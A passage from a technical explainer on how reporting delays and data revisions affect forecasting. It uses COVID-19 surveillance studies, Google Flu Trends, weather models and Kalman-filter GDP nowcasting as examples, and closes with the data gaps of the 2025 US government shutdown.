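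Reporting delays can also cancel the lead that case counts have over hospital admissions. Cases dated by test best matched admissions three days later in Massachusetts and four days later in California. But the latest three days of these counts tended to be incomplete in Massachusetts and the latest seven in California, so waiting for complete counts would have used up the lead in both states, before allowing for the delay in reporting admissions. Cases dated by report were complete sooner, but they moved at about the same time as admissions. Even when researchers gave their models final case counts without delay, forecasts of admissions did not consistently improve.

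Forecasters cannot use early figures that the publisher withholds. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, in *Epidemic Tracking and Forecasting*, note that health agencies traditionally withhold figures until they are fairly stable. The US National Center for Health Statistics, for example, did not release a state's share of deaths due to pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19 until it had at least 20% of the expected death records, which could take several weeks. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani argue that even highly provisional values can be very informative if someone keeps the old versions. An agency worried about misleading the public could label such values clearly or release them only to forecasters.

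### Five indicators in 306 regions

McDonald and colleagues tested whether extra predictors help in real time. They forecast COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people in 306 US hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties that share major hospitals. The forecasts covered every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, at horizons of 7 to 21 days.

Their starting point was an autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own past. It used the seven-day average of cases on the forecast date and one and two weeks earlier. They then added one indicator X at the same three dates:

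quantile of Y(t + h) = α + β₀Y(t) + β₁Y(t − 7) + β₂Y(t − 14) + γ₀X(t) + γ₁X(t − 7) + γ₂X(t − 14).

Here Y is the case rate and h is the number of days ahead. They fitted the equation separately for each of seven quantiles at each horizon, using the latest 21 days of data pooled across all regions (6,426 examples). Except for the search data, the models received only values available on the forecast date.

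The last column of the next table applies the time-advantage rule. It gives the lead at which each indicator's time advantage over case reports would be zero, which is the indicator's latency minus that of case reports.

| Signal | Latency in 2020 | Revisions | Break-even lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases (the target) | 1 day | Frequent and unpredictable | – |
| Claims A: visits for COVID-like symptoms | 3–5 days | Large but regular | 2–4 days |
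| Claims A: visits with confirmed COVID-19 | 3–5 days | Large but regular | 2–4 days |
| Claims B: visits for COVID-like symptoms | 3–5 days | Large but regular | 2–4 days |
| Survey: share of people who know someone ill nearby | 2 days | Rare | 1 day |
| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | At least 7 days | None expected | At least 6 days |

Claims A came from the company Change Healthcare and claims B from other health-system partners. Delphi ran the survey itself through Facebook.

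All the models beat a baseline that repeated the latest case rate, but by at most about 20% in weighted interval score (WIS), narrowing to about 10% at three weeks. Much of the improvement came from the autoregression alone. Confirmed COVID-19 visits and claims B added the most at short horizons, and the survey added the most at long ones. Symptom visits from claims A added almost nothing.

McDonald and colleagues also predicted "hotspots", regions where cases would rise by at least 25% in a week. They scored these predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen hotspot above a randomly chosen non-hotspot. Confirmed COVID-19 visits and claims B again helped most. Symptom visits from claims A also did well this time, perhaps because a model that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 is less sensitive to extreme inputs.

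To check whether the gains came from the indicators rather than the extra coefficients, the researchers replaced each indicator with random draws from its past values. The improvement essentially disappeared. They describe the gains from the real indicators as clear but modest, and less certain for whole states, where case counts are less noisy and the autoregression is harder to beat.

The indicators improved forecasts most when cases were flat or falling, which limits their use for early warning. When cases were rising, both series of symptom visits could make the forecast worse. This may be because the indicators tended to lead cases more clearly in flat or falling periods than in rising ones. An average lead can therefore overstate how much notice a forecaster gets at the start of a wave.

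### How final data changed the ranking

When McDonald and colleagues repeated the tests with final data, the models appeared up to 10% more accurate. That overstatement is large, given that the best models beat the baseline by only about 20%.

Symptom visits from claims A and claims B measure the same thing in different health systems. They performed very similarly on final data, but claims B did better on the data available at the time because its revisions were smaller. A team comparing them on a current download would not have seen this advantage.

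Two indicators with the same lead and latency can differ in usefulness if the values of one are less reliable when they first appear. The time-advantage rule does not account for this. McDonald and colleagues did not nowcast the claims before using them. They expect that nowcasting would have improved the results, and the regular revisions to claims make this plausible.

### A search signal without its delay

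The searches were the only indicator that beat the autoregression on average while cases were rising. This is the most attractive result in the study, but a forecaster could not have achieved it in 2020.

Google began publishing the data in early September 2020, so no earlier vintages exist. For the rest of the year, the data were always at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues used the final values as if they had no latency, reasoning that there was no reason for the values to change after publication and that Google could in principle have released them sooner.

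That makes it a fair test of what prompt search data might offer. But because cases were one day late, the test gave searches a time advantage of their lead plus one day, while the published search data would have had their lead minus at least six days. This difference of at least a week matters most in a rising epidemic, when the newest values change fastest, and that was when searches seemed to help. The comparison with the other indicators is also uneven, since the claims and survey data kept their real delays.

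Other choices may have reduced the measured benefit of the searches. Google withheld values where privacy protection would have swamped a small search count, leaving data for an average of 105 of the 306 regions, and the researchers entered zeros for the rest. They also fitted one set of coefficients to all regions, although search levels were not comparable between them. The study shows that searches contained useful information about rising cases, but only a test with the real delay could show whether any of that information would still have been useful by the time it was available.

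The survey provides better evidence of a lead that forecasters can use in real time. Its data arrived with a two-day delay, hardly changed after publication and improved forecasts even three weeks ahead.

### Indicators of hospital admissions in England

Analysts in England considered latency before they measured how far any predictor led COVID-19 admissions. They wanted early signs of admissions at 121 hospital trusts during the Omicron waves of 2021/22, and public health officials had told them that 14 days' notice would be useful. They excluded any source that took more than a week to reach them. The national infection survey correlated strongly with admissions, but its results came too late and its samples were too small for individual hospitals.

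A one-week cut-off is practical, though it is stricter than the time-advantage rule. It would exclude a source that arrives ten days late but leads admissions by 20 days, even though that source would still be ahead of admissions reported after one day.

| Source | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | Daily | None |
| NHS 111, a health advice service | Daily | 1 day |
| Rapid home tests | Weekly | Varies with the day |
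| NHS COVID-19 app | Weekly | Varies with the day |

Several groups of search terms and NHS 111 outcomes led admissions by more than ten days in the first two Omicron waves, according to a method that stretches one series to fit another. Some of these leads were shorter when measured with simple correlations. Rapid tests tended to lag behind admissions in the first wave but did better later. The same indicator could lead admissions at some hospitals and lag behind them at others.

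The analysts measured these leads as associations and did not test whether the indicators improved a forecast. They smoothed each complete series with a method that uses later values, and for rapid tests they had only the revised data. Given the delays, searches and NHS 111 data seem to have been the most promising candidates, but the changes between waves are a reason not to rely on either alone.

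### Colorado's best predictor had no lead

In *Identifying real-time surveillance indicators that can be used to estimate COVID-19 hospital*, Grover, Hill and colleagues compared seven indicators in Colorado from October 2020 to March 2024. They rebuilt much of the data from files the state had posted at the time. For wastewater they had only final values, so they hid the latest four days to represent the laboratory processing delay.

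Wastewater led admissions by three days during the federal public health emergency, which ended in May 2023, and by zero days afterwards. If admissions were one day late, its time advantage was

3 − 4 + 1 = 0 days during the emergency, and 0 − 4 + 1 = −3 days afterwards.

Used alone, wastewater ranked fifth of seven indicators in the first period and last of six in the second. Yet removing it from a model with all seven raised the mean absolute error by 1.6, more than removing real-time admissions did (1.4). The wastewater data apparently contained information that the other sources lacked.

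The most valuable indicator was the number of COVID-19 patients already in hospital. Removing it raised the error by 6.3, although it did not lead admissions in either period. It was reported promptly and not revised. After the emergency, the two measures of test positivity appeared to lead admissions by 13 days, but dropping them did not make the forecasts worse. Thirteen days was the longest lead the researchers tried, so the figure may be an artefact of the search.

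The Colorado results are more about estimating current admissions than forecasting future ones. In two of the three tests for the emergency period, the training data included dates after the test period. For the period after the emergency, the researchers measured only how well the models fitted the data. Leaving out wastewater lowered the variance explained from 97.5% to 97.3%. The case for using wastewater is therefore stronger during the emergency than after it.

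### Wastewater one and two weeks late

In Virginia, wastewater results sometimes arrived one or two weeks late. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such delays would worsen weekly forecasts of COVID-19 admissions. They used samples taken from October 2021 to December 2023 at 36 treatment plants serving about half the state's population.

Their main model predicts admissions and wastewater levels together, each from the last two weeks of both. They refitted it every week on a short window of recent data because the relationship between the two kept changing. Wastewater usually led admissions by one to two weeks during surges, but at other times the lead disappeared or reversed. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the outcome four weeks later.

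| Phase | Admissions only | Admissions model with wastewater added | Joint model with wastewater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Flat | 64% | 32% | 82% |
| Falling | 56% | 43% | 73% |

The joint model did best in every phase, although its intervals were still much too narrow. Adding wastewater to the ordinary admissions model helped very little in one phase and made it worse in the other two, so part of the joint model's advantage may come from its structure rather than from wastewater. The comparison does not include a joint model without wastewater, which would have separated the two effects.

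Adiga and colleagues then withheld the latest one or two weeks of wastewater data. Both delays made the joint model less accurate, but it still had a better WIS than the admissions-only model. If wastewater leads admissions by 7 to 14 days and admissions are reported on time, its time advantage is 0 to 7 days after a one-week delay and −7 to 0 days after a two-week delay. Being ahead of admissions therefore can't explain why the joint model still did better with the two-week delay.

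The test delayed only the wastewater data. The admissions data came from a file that the researchers accessed in May 2024, so every forecast used admissions values that were up to date and mostly final. Admissions data available in real time would have been later and less reliable, which might have made wastewater more useful. The experiment shows that the model still works with late wastewater data, but not how it would have performed with real-time admissions data.

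### Why a late predictor can still help

A predictor with no time advantage can still correct errors in the target's newest value. Suppose the latest case count and a survey describe the same day, and each has independent noise with variance 1. Their average has a noise variance of 0.5, so the forecast starts from a better estimate even though the survey is no more recent. McDonald and colleagues suggest that such averaging explains part of the gain in their smaller regions.

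Independent sources are most useful when the official one fails. The backlog of 4,810 cases that caused the Bexar County spike described earlier did not affect Delphi's survey, although the survey had only about 350 responses a day there. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* also shows that US case reports dipped around Thanksgiving and New Year, when health departments were closed, but the survey had no such dips.

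The COVID-19 share of claims rose at the same holidays because people postponed routine appointments. A forecaster who used claims to fill the holiday gap in case reports would have needed to correct for this. Two sources can be wrong on the same day for different reasons, so their errors are not always independent.

### Google Flu Trends and the value of old official data

Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of a predictor that was available sooner than the official data. From 2008 to 2015, Google used search activity to estimate the current level of influenza-like illness in the United States, while the CDC's figures were one to two weeks behind. In the winter of 2012/13, Google's estimates rose to about twice the CDC's figure. Projecting the CDC's two-week-old data forward would have been more accurate.

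Late data can win because epidemics change gradually. Take the series from the earlier worked example, which has a variance of 4 and keeps 90% of its distance from the average each week. An exact official value from two weeks ago predicts the current one with an error variance of

4 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 1.38.

Suppose searches measure the current value with a noise variance of 3. The best estimate from searches alone has an error variance of (4 × 3) ÷ (4 + 3), or about 1.71. The official value is two weeks old and still better. Using both reduces the error variance to

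1 ÷ (1/1.38 + 1/3) ≈ 0.94,

which is 31% lower than with the official value alone. Searches would beat the official value on their own only if their noise variance were below about 2.1.

The calculation assumes that the noise averages zero, but Google's estimates stayed too high for long periods. More searches would not have revealed the error. The CDC's figures could reveal it, because they showed how far off the search estimates had been two weeks before. A forecaster can use that gap to adjust the current estimate, as long as the error changes slowly. Any predictor that is available promptly should therefore be compared with a forecast from the target's own delayed data, rather than with no forecast.

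The evaluation period also matters. Mellor and colleagues cite an assessment of Google Flu Trends as a good example. It scored the time before the 2009 influenza pandemic and each pandemic wave separately. A single average could have hidden a change in how people searched.

### Weather models change inputs between training and use

Latency is an especially severe problem in weather forecasting, because a forecast that starts several days late is nearly worthless. Many machine-learning weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining historical observations with one fixed version of a forecasting model, which produces a long and consistent record. But preliminary ERA5 data are released about five days late, and the final version takes two to three months. If a ten-day forecast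 started from the preliminary data, about five of its days would already have passed.

In live use, the models therefore start from an operational analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that a weather centre produces within hours. It describes the same quantities as the reanalysis, such as temperature, wind and pressure, but comes from a newer version of the forecasting system, often at a finer resolution. The inputs therefore differ slightly from the data the models were trained on, as they do when an economic model is trained on revised data and run on first releases.

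ECMWF dealt with this in its machine-learning system, AIFS, by training first on decades of ERA5 and then on a shorter period of recent operational analyses. Google DeepMind did the same for a version of its GraphCast model. Training on the long archive lets the model learn how weather develops, and training on the recent analyses adapts it to the inputs it will receive. The second step has to use analyses from a period when the operational system was similar to the current one, so it may have to be repeated after a major upgrade.

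## Combining predictors that are published on different schedules

A forecaster who uses several predictors must handle several latencies at once. The table shows when some US figures for July and August 2025 came out, as of 8 September. The dates come from the Atlanta Fed's (2025) release log for GDPNow, its model for estimating GDP growth before the first official figure is published.

| Series | July value | August value |
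|---|---|---|
| Survey of manufacturers (ISM) | 1 August | 2 September |
| Employment | 1 August | 5 September |
| Consumer prices | 12 August | missing |
| Industrial production | 15 August | missing |
| International trade | 4 September | missing |
| Wholesale trade | missing | missing |

The Institute for Supply Management (ISM) runs the survey, which asks purchasing managers about their business. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, call the uneven end of such a table a "jagged edge". An ordinary regression needs a number in every column, but cutting the table back to June, the last complete month, would discard two months of survey and employment data.

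### Three ways to deal with the gaps

The simplest solution is to shift each series by its latency, so that August's survey is in the same row as July's trade figures and June's wholesale trade. The regression is then fitted to past rows with the same offsets. This works with almost any model, but the offsets change whenever new data come out. Three days later, August's consumer prices were available, so a coefficient estimated for prices two months old would no longer have been right.

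A forecaster can instead fit a separate model, with its own coefficients, for each pattern of availability, but this can require many models. Ten series that can each be present or missing have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A regular calendar produces far fewer, but the 15 groups of monthly releases that Giannone and colleagues use would still require 45 models per quarter. An unexpected delay could also create a pattern that no existing model covers.

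A state-space model can handle values that haven't been published yet without filling them in first. It assumes that all the series depend partly on something unobserved, such as the general state of the economy, and estimates that from whatever values are available. The same coefficients apply no matter which values are missing.

With a long history and a correct model, the three approaches should give similar forecasts. But the state-space model makes stronger assumptions. It must describe how all the series move together, and it usually treats a gap as uninformative. That would be wrong if hospitals stopped reporting because they had too many patients, since the gap would then be a sign of high admissions.

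### A common factor and a filter

Giannone and colleagues used about 200 monthly US series to estimate GDP growth in the current quarter. A regression with 200 predictors would have far too many coefficients for the available quarters, so they summarised the series with two common factors. With one factor f, the model is

series i in month t = average of series i + λᵢ × f(t) + noise,

f(t) = a × f(t − 1) + shock.

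The loading λᵢ measures how strongly a series responds to the factor, and a measures how much of the factor persists into the next month. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the table back to the last month with a value for every series. Estimate the factor there with principal components, which are weighted averages that capture as much of the series' common movement as possible.
2. Use regressions on this complete part to estimate the loadings, the persistence and the size of the noise in each series.
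3. Run a Kalman filter over the whole table, including the uneven end. For each month, the filter predicts the factor from the previous month and corrects the prediction with the values available. A second pass, the Kalman smoother, uses later months to improve the estimates for earlier ones.
4. Regress past GDP growth on the factor and apply the coefficients to the current quarter.

The third step handles gaps by setting the noise variance of a missing value to infinity. For a series with a loading of 1, the correction is

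new estimate = old estimate + weight × (published value − expected value),

weight = P ÷ (P + R),

where P is the variance of the error in the old estimate and R is the variance of the noise in the series. If R is infinite, the weight is zero and the missing value has no effect. If every value for a month is missing, the estimate is simply the forecast from the month before.

The first step needs a complete block of data, which is a problem when a series began recently or has a gap in the middle. *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets with arbitrary pattern* (Bańbura and Modugno, 2010) removed this restriction by using the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm estimates the factors using provisional coefficients, re-estimates the coefficients while allowing for uncertainty about the factors, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. It can therefore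 use series with different starting dates, frequencies and publication delays.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the nowcast of GDP growth is 2% plus the factor. For simplicity, one month's factor stands for the whole quarter. Before any data arrive, the factor has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A survey comes out first and has a noise variance of 1. Industrial production comes out later but is more precise, with a noise variance of 0.25. Both are scaled to have a loading of 1.

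The survey result is 1.5. The model's forecast was 0, so the surprise is 1.5 and its weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The factor rises to 0.75 and the nowcast to 2.75%. The factor's variance falls to 0.5.

Production then comes in at 0.6. The model's updated forecast was 0.75, so the surprise is −0.15. Its weight is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67. The factor falls to 0.65 and the nowcast to 2.65%, even though production was above average. The variance is now about 0.17.

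If 80% of the factor persists and the monthly shock has a variance of 0.36, next month's forecast is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, with a variance of 0.8² × 0.17 + 0.36 ≈ 0.47. The next survey will have a weight of only 0.47 ÷ (0.47 + 1) = 0.32, because last month's data already provide some information.

*Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "news" for the differences between released data and the model's forecasts of them. News can come from new observations as well as revisions. A forecaster can multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results to explain why the nowcast changed between two dates.

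This works only if surprises are unpredictable. GDPNow's forecast used to change by large, partly predictable amounts when the ISM survey came out, because the survey's noise persisted from month to month. If a survey has been too optimistic for three months, a fourth optimistic result should not count as a full surprise. The model has allowed for persistent noise since April 2018, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model*, which also records older changes.

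### Why an early survey can matter more than a better number

In the worked example, the reduction in the factor's variance depends on the order in which the data arrive.

| Series | If it comes out first | If it comes out second |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Industrial production | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Production is the better measure whichever series comes out first. But when the survey comes out first, it removes half of the original uncertainty and production removes only a third. If production came out first, the survey would add almost nothing. A series can therefore lose most of its value to a forecaster because another agency starts publishing sooner.

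Giannone and colleagues sorted 35 monthly US data releases into 15 groups and recalculated the nowcast after adding each group. The group that reduced uncertainty most combined the Philadelphia Fed's survey of manufacturers with data on new housing. It was the first group with any information about the current month, which came from the survey. Industrial production, which economists watch closely, added essentially nothing after the earlier releases.

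In a test covering 1995 to 2004, the model became more accurate than a forecast of constant growth only after the employment report in the second month of the quarter, which was the first official data on economic activity in that quarter. During the first month, the model was less accurate than the constant-growth forecast, and adding the previous month's industrial production increased its error. Beyond the current quarter, neither the model nor the Survey of Professional Forecasters was more accurate than the constant-growth forecast.

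This ranking compares groups of releases, so it does not give the value of the Philadelphia survey alone. The researchers also assumed that financial data arrived only at the end of each month, which understates the value of daily prices. They used data downloaded in March 2005 for the whole test, rather than the data available at each forecast date. Surveys are usually revised less than official figures, so using the original data would probably have favoured the surveys even more.

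*Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2005), an earlier version of the study, split each release's contribution into timeliness and economic content. Basselier, de Antonio Liedo and Langenus found that surveys, besides being timely, contain relevant information that official data do not seem to capture. A survey may therefore still be worth using after the official figures for the same month are out.

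The usual test, which removes one series from the finished data set and measures how much the forecasts worsen, doesn't account for when each series is published. Giannone and colleagues give the example of two series that always move together perfectly. Removing either one makes no difference, yet in real time all the information comes from whichever is published first.

### Revisions to earlier months

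A release usually contains a new value and changes to old ones. A system that reads only the newest number would miss those changes.

The simplest way to handle revisions is to replace the old values and run the filter again. Suppose the production figure in the example is later revised from 0.6 to 0.3. Its weight in the final estimate was two-thirds, so the factor for that month falls by 0.2, from 0.65 to 0.45, and the forecast for the next month falls from 0.52 to 0.36. To explain the change in the nowcast, a forecaster should record this effect separately from the surprise in the newest value.

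Rerunning the filter uses the revised number but treats first releases as if they were as reliable as later ones. If revisions are noise, the model can give first releases a larger noise variance. Raising this variance for production from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.50. If revisions are news, this adjustment is wrong. Another option is to treat each published version as a separate series. Basselier (2022), which complains that many nowcasting papers "pretend data revisions do not exist", describes a model built roughly this way from the figures in successive press releases.

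There are practical reasons for leaving revisions out. Giannone and colleagues could not find old vintages for all of their 200 series. A separate revision model for each series would also add many coefficients to a method designed to have few.

They argue that a common factor is fairly robust to revisions as long as errors in different series are only weakly related. With 100 series whose revision errors each have a variance of 1, the average error has a variance of 0.01 if the errors are independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the variance is

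(1 + 99 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = 0.21,

which is 21 times as high. The argument is therefore weakest when one correction affects many inputs, such as an annual benchmark revision that changes employment figures for dozens of industries.

### The US shutdown of late 2025

Nowcasting models are built for a release calendar that is roughly the same every month. From 1 October to 12 November 2025, a lapse in funding shut down much of the US government, including most of its statistical work. BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* lists dozens of affected releases. The table combines some of them with GDP dates from BEA (2025) and trade dates from a separate BEA notice.

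| Data | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September employment report | 3 October | Came out on 20 November |
| September consumer prices | 15 October | Came out on 24 October |
| October payrolls | 7 November | Came out on 16 December with November's |
| October unemployment rate | 7 November | BLS never collected the data |
| October consumer prices | 13 November | BLS never collected most of the data |
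| October producer prices | 14 November | BLS collected them late, for release on 14 January |
| Third-quarter GDP | Late October | First estimate came out on 23 December |
| October international trade | 4 December | Moved to 8 January |

BLS cancelled its October employment report but still published the payroll figures, because employers keep records. It did not try to reconstruct the household survey data behind the unemployment rate. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Phantom Figures*, calls the missing values for unemployment and consumer prices unprecedented.

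Delays also spread to agencies that were still open. The Federal Reserve postponed its industrial production figures because they use data from other agencies, according to MNI's *US Macro Weekly*. MNI planned to follow weekly retail data and regional manufacturing surveys instead. Another forecaster, dbachman, stopped updating a GDP model, according to *Looking at alternative data about the US economy*.

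GDPNow kept running on whatever data were available. investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow growth estimate for Q3 remains at 3.8%* (2025) reports that the update of 7 October used only one new input, an ISM survey of service companies, and that the Atlanta Fed deferred the next update until there were more data. Between then and mid-November, the estimate for third-quarter growth hardly changed, and the model's log contains only five major releases: a Treasury statement, home sales, September's consumer prices and two ISM surveys.

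| Date | New data | GDPNow estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Consumer spending, revised second-quarter GDP and others | 3.9% |
| 7 October | ISM services survey | 3.8% |
| 5 November | ISM services survey | 4.0% |
| 20 November | September employment, home sales | 4.2% |
| 5 December | Consumer spending | 3.5% |
| 11 December | Trade, wholesale trade | 3.6% |

BEA's first estimate was 4.3%, which it raised to 4.4% in January (*Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)*). GDPNow was closer in early November, with most of September's data missing, than after receiving much of the backlog. One quarter is too little evidence to conclude that the missing data were useless. BEA had announced that it would update the July to September spending figures together with GDP, so revisions may explain part of GDPNow's later error.

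The choice of model made a bigger difference than the missing releases. At the end of October, the New York Fed's nowcast was 2.35% and GDPNow's was 3.9%, according to Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*. BEA's first estimate fell outside the New York Fed's 50% interval of 1.32% to 3.41%, which should happen half the time even with a well-calibrated model.

An earlier simulation helps explain why GDPNow's estimate was so stable. The partial shutdown of 2018/19 delayed 19 of the 37 inputs to the New York Fed's model. *Monitoring Economic Conditions during a Government Shutdown* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, simulated such a shutdown in each of 64 past quarters by freezing the affected series about a week before the quarter began. The errors for the quarter that had just ended were almost the same as with complete data, because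 most of the useful information had already arrived. The researchers expected a greater loss of accuracy in the current quarter's nowcast if delays continued past the middle of the quarter.

The 2019 result is less reassuring for the fourth quarter of 2025. In the earlier shutdown, employment data, which are among the first useful figures for a new quarter, came out as usual. In 2025, BLS published September's employment report 48 days late and released October's payroll figures together with November's. BEA postponed its first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP because it would not have enough source data by the planned date of 29 January.

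### Two months of inflation in one number

BLS published price levels for November but not for October, so forecasters could calculate the change from September to November but not the change in October or November alone.

The Cleveland Fed's inflation model needs monthly rates. *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) explains that the bank filled in October's rate with the model's own estimate and calculated November's from the rest of the published two-month increase. Suppose the model's estimate was 0.25% for each month and the published two-month increase was 0.30%. October's rate would then be 0.25% and November's 0.05%, so the entire forecast error of 0.20 percentage points would be assigned to November.

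Liberty Street Economics' *Seeing Through the Shutdown’s Missing Inflation Data* (2026) describes a state-space solution from the New York Fed. Its researchers changed the equation that links the data to the model, so that the November observation became

two-month change = October inflation + November inflation.

In the same example, the surprise is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. If the two monthly rates are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the filter assigns −0.10 to each and estimates 0.15% for both months. This is more reasonable than attributing the whole surprise to November. The choice affects the forecast because the latest month usually has the most influence on the next one. The Cleveland Fed's method is easier to add to an existing system, and the bank made clear that the monthly figures depended on its model.

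Neither method corrects an error in the November level. BLS carried September's prices forward to October, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. It collects rents from each group of homes every six months, so for the group due in October it carried forward April's rents, and measured rents did not change that month. If rents were rising steadily by 0.3% a month, the index would show 0% for October, 0.3% for November and about 0.6% the following April, when BLS surveyed those homes again. BLS documented this in advance, so a forecaster could have allowed for the missing increase and the later catch-up.

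BLS also began collecting November's prices only on the 14th, which gave holiday discounts more influence than usual. After the November release, the New York Fed's estimate of that month's consumer inflation, using a related price index, dropped from 0.23% to 0.12%. The apparent slowdown disappeared once December's data were included. When the researchers treated the November figures as missing too, the model estimated that inflation was nearly constant or rising slightly from September to November. A model may therefore need a larger noise variance for the first value after an interruption, even if the agency publishes that value without a warning.

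### A routine for running the forecast

A record of each input's latency should include the reference period, the planned and actual release dates, and any other agency whose data the input depends on. An average latency is not enough, because a release can come out much later than planned. September's employment report was due three days after the end of the month and came out 51 days after it. For weekly health data, the record should also list holidays and other days when laboratories or offices are closed.

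The forecaster should save the complete input table at every run, with a date, the model version and the forecast. Charles, Liedo and colleagues describe an open-source nowcasting tool that can make this easier. It stores models and data vintages and shows how new data changed the forecast. The snapshots should also keep the publisher's notes, so that the system can wait for late data, such as October's payrolls, without waiting for data that will never exist, such as October's unemployment rate.

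Missing values need a code of their own. BLS's data service returns a dash for October's consumer prices, which careless software might turn into a zero. In the worked example, a regression trained on both inputs would estimate the factor as

0.17 × survey + 0.67 × production.

With a survey result of 1.5 and a false zero for production, the factor would be 0.25. The right estimate from the survey alone is 0.75, so the mistake would lower the GDP nowcast by half a percentage point.

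A state-space model finds the right weights automatically when an input is missing, but a regression or a neural network usually needs a fallback model trained without that input. The forecaster should prepare a fallback for every important feed and test it by hiding the feed on past dates, as the New York Fed did. The test also shows how much to widen the intervals. In the example, losing production raises the standard deviation of the factor's error from 0.41 to 0.71, so its interval should be 73% wider.

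Forecasters should decide beforehand how late a feed may be before they switch to the fallback model, because under pressure they may otherwise choose the model whose answer they prefer. When the feed returns, they can run both models for a few releases. A large difference between the forecasts may reflect real information or, as with November's consumer prices, be a sign that the returning data are not yet back to normal.
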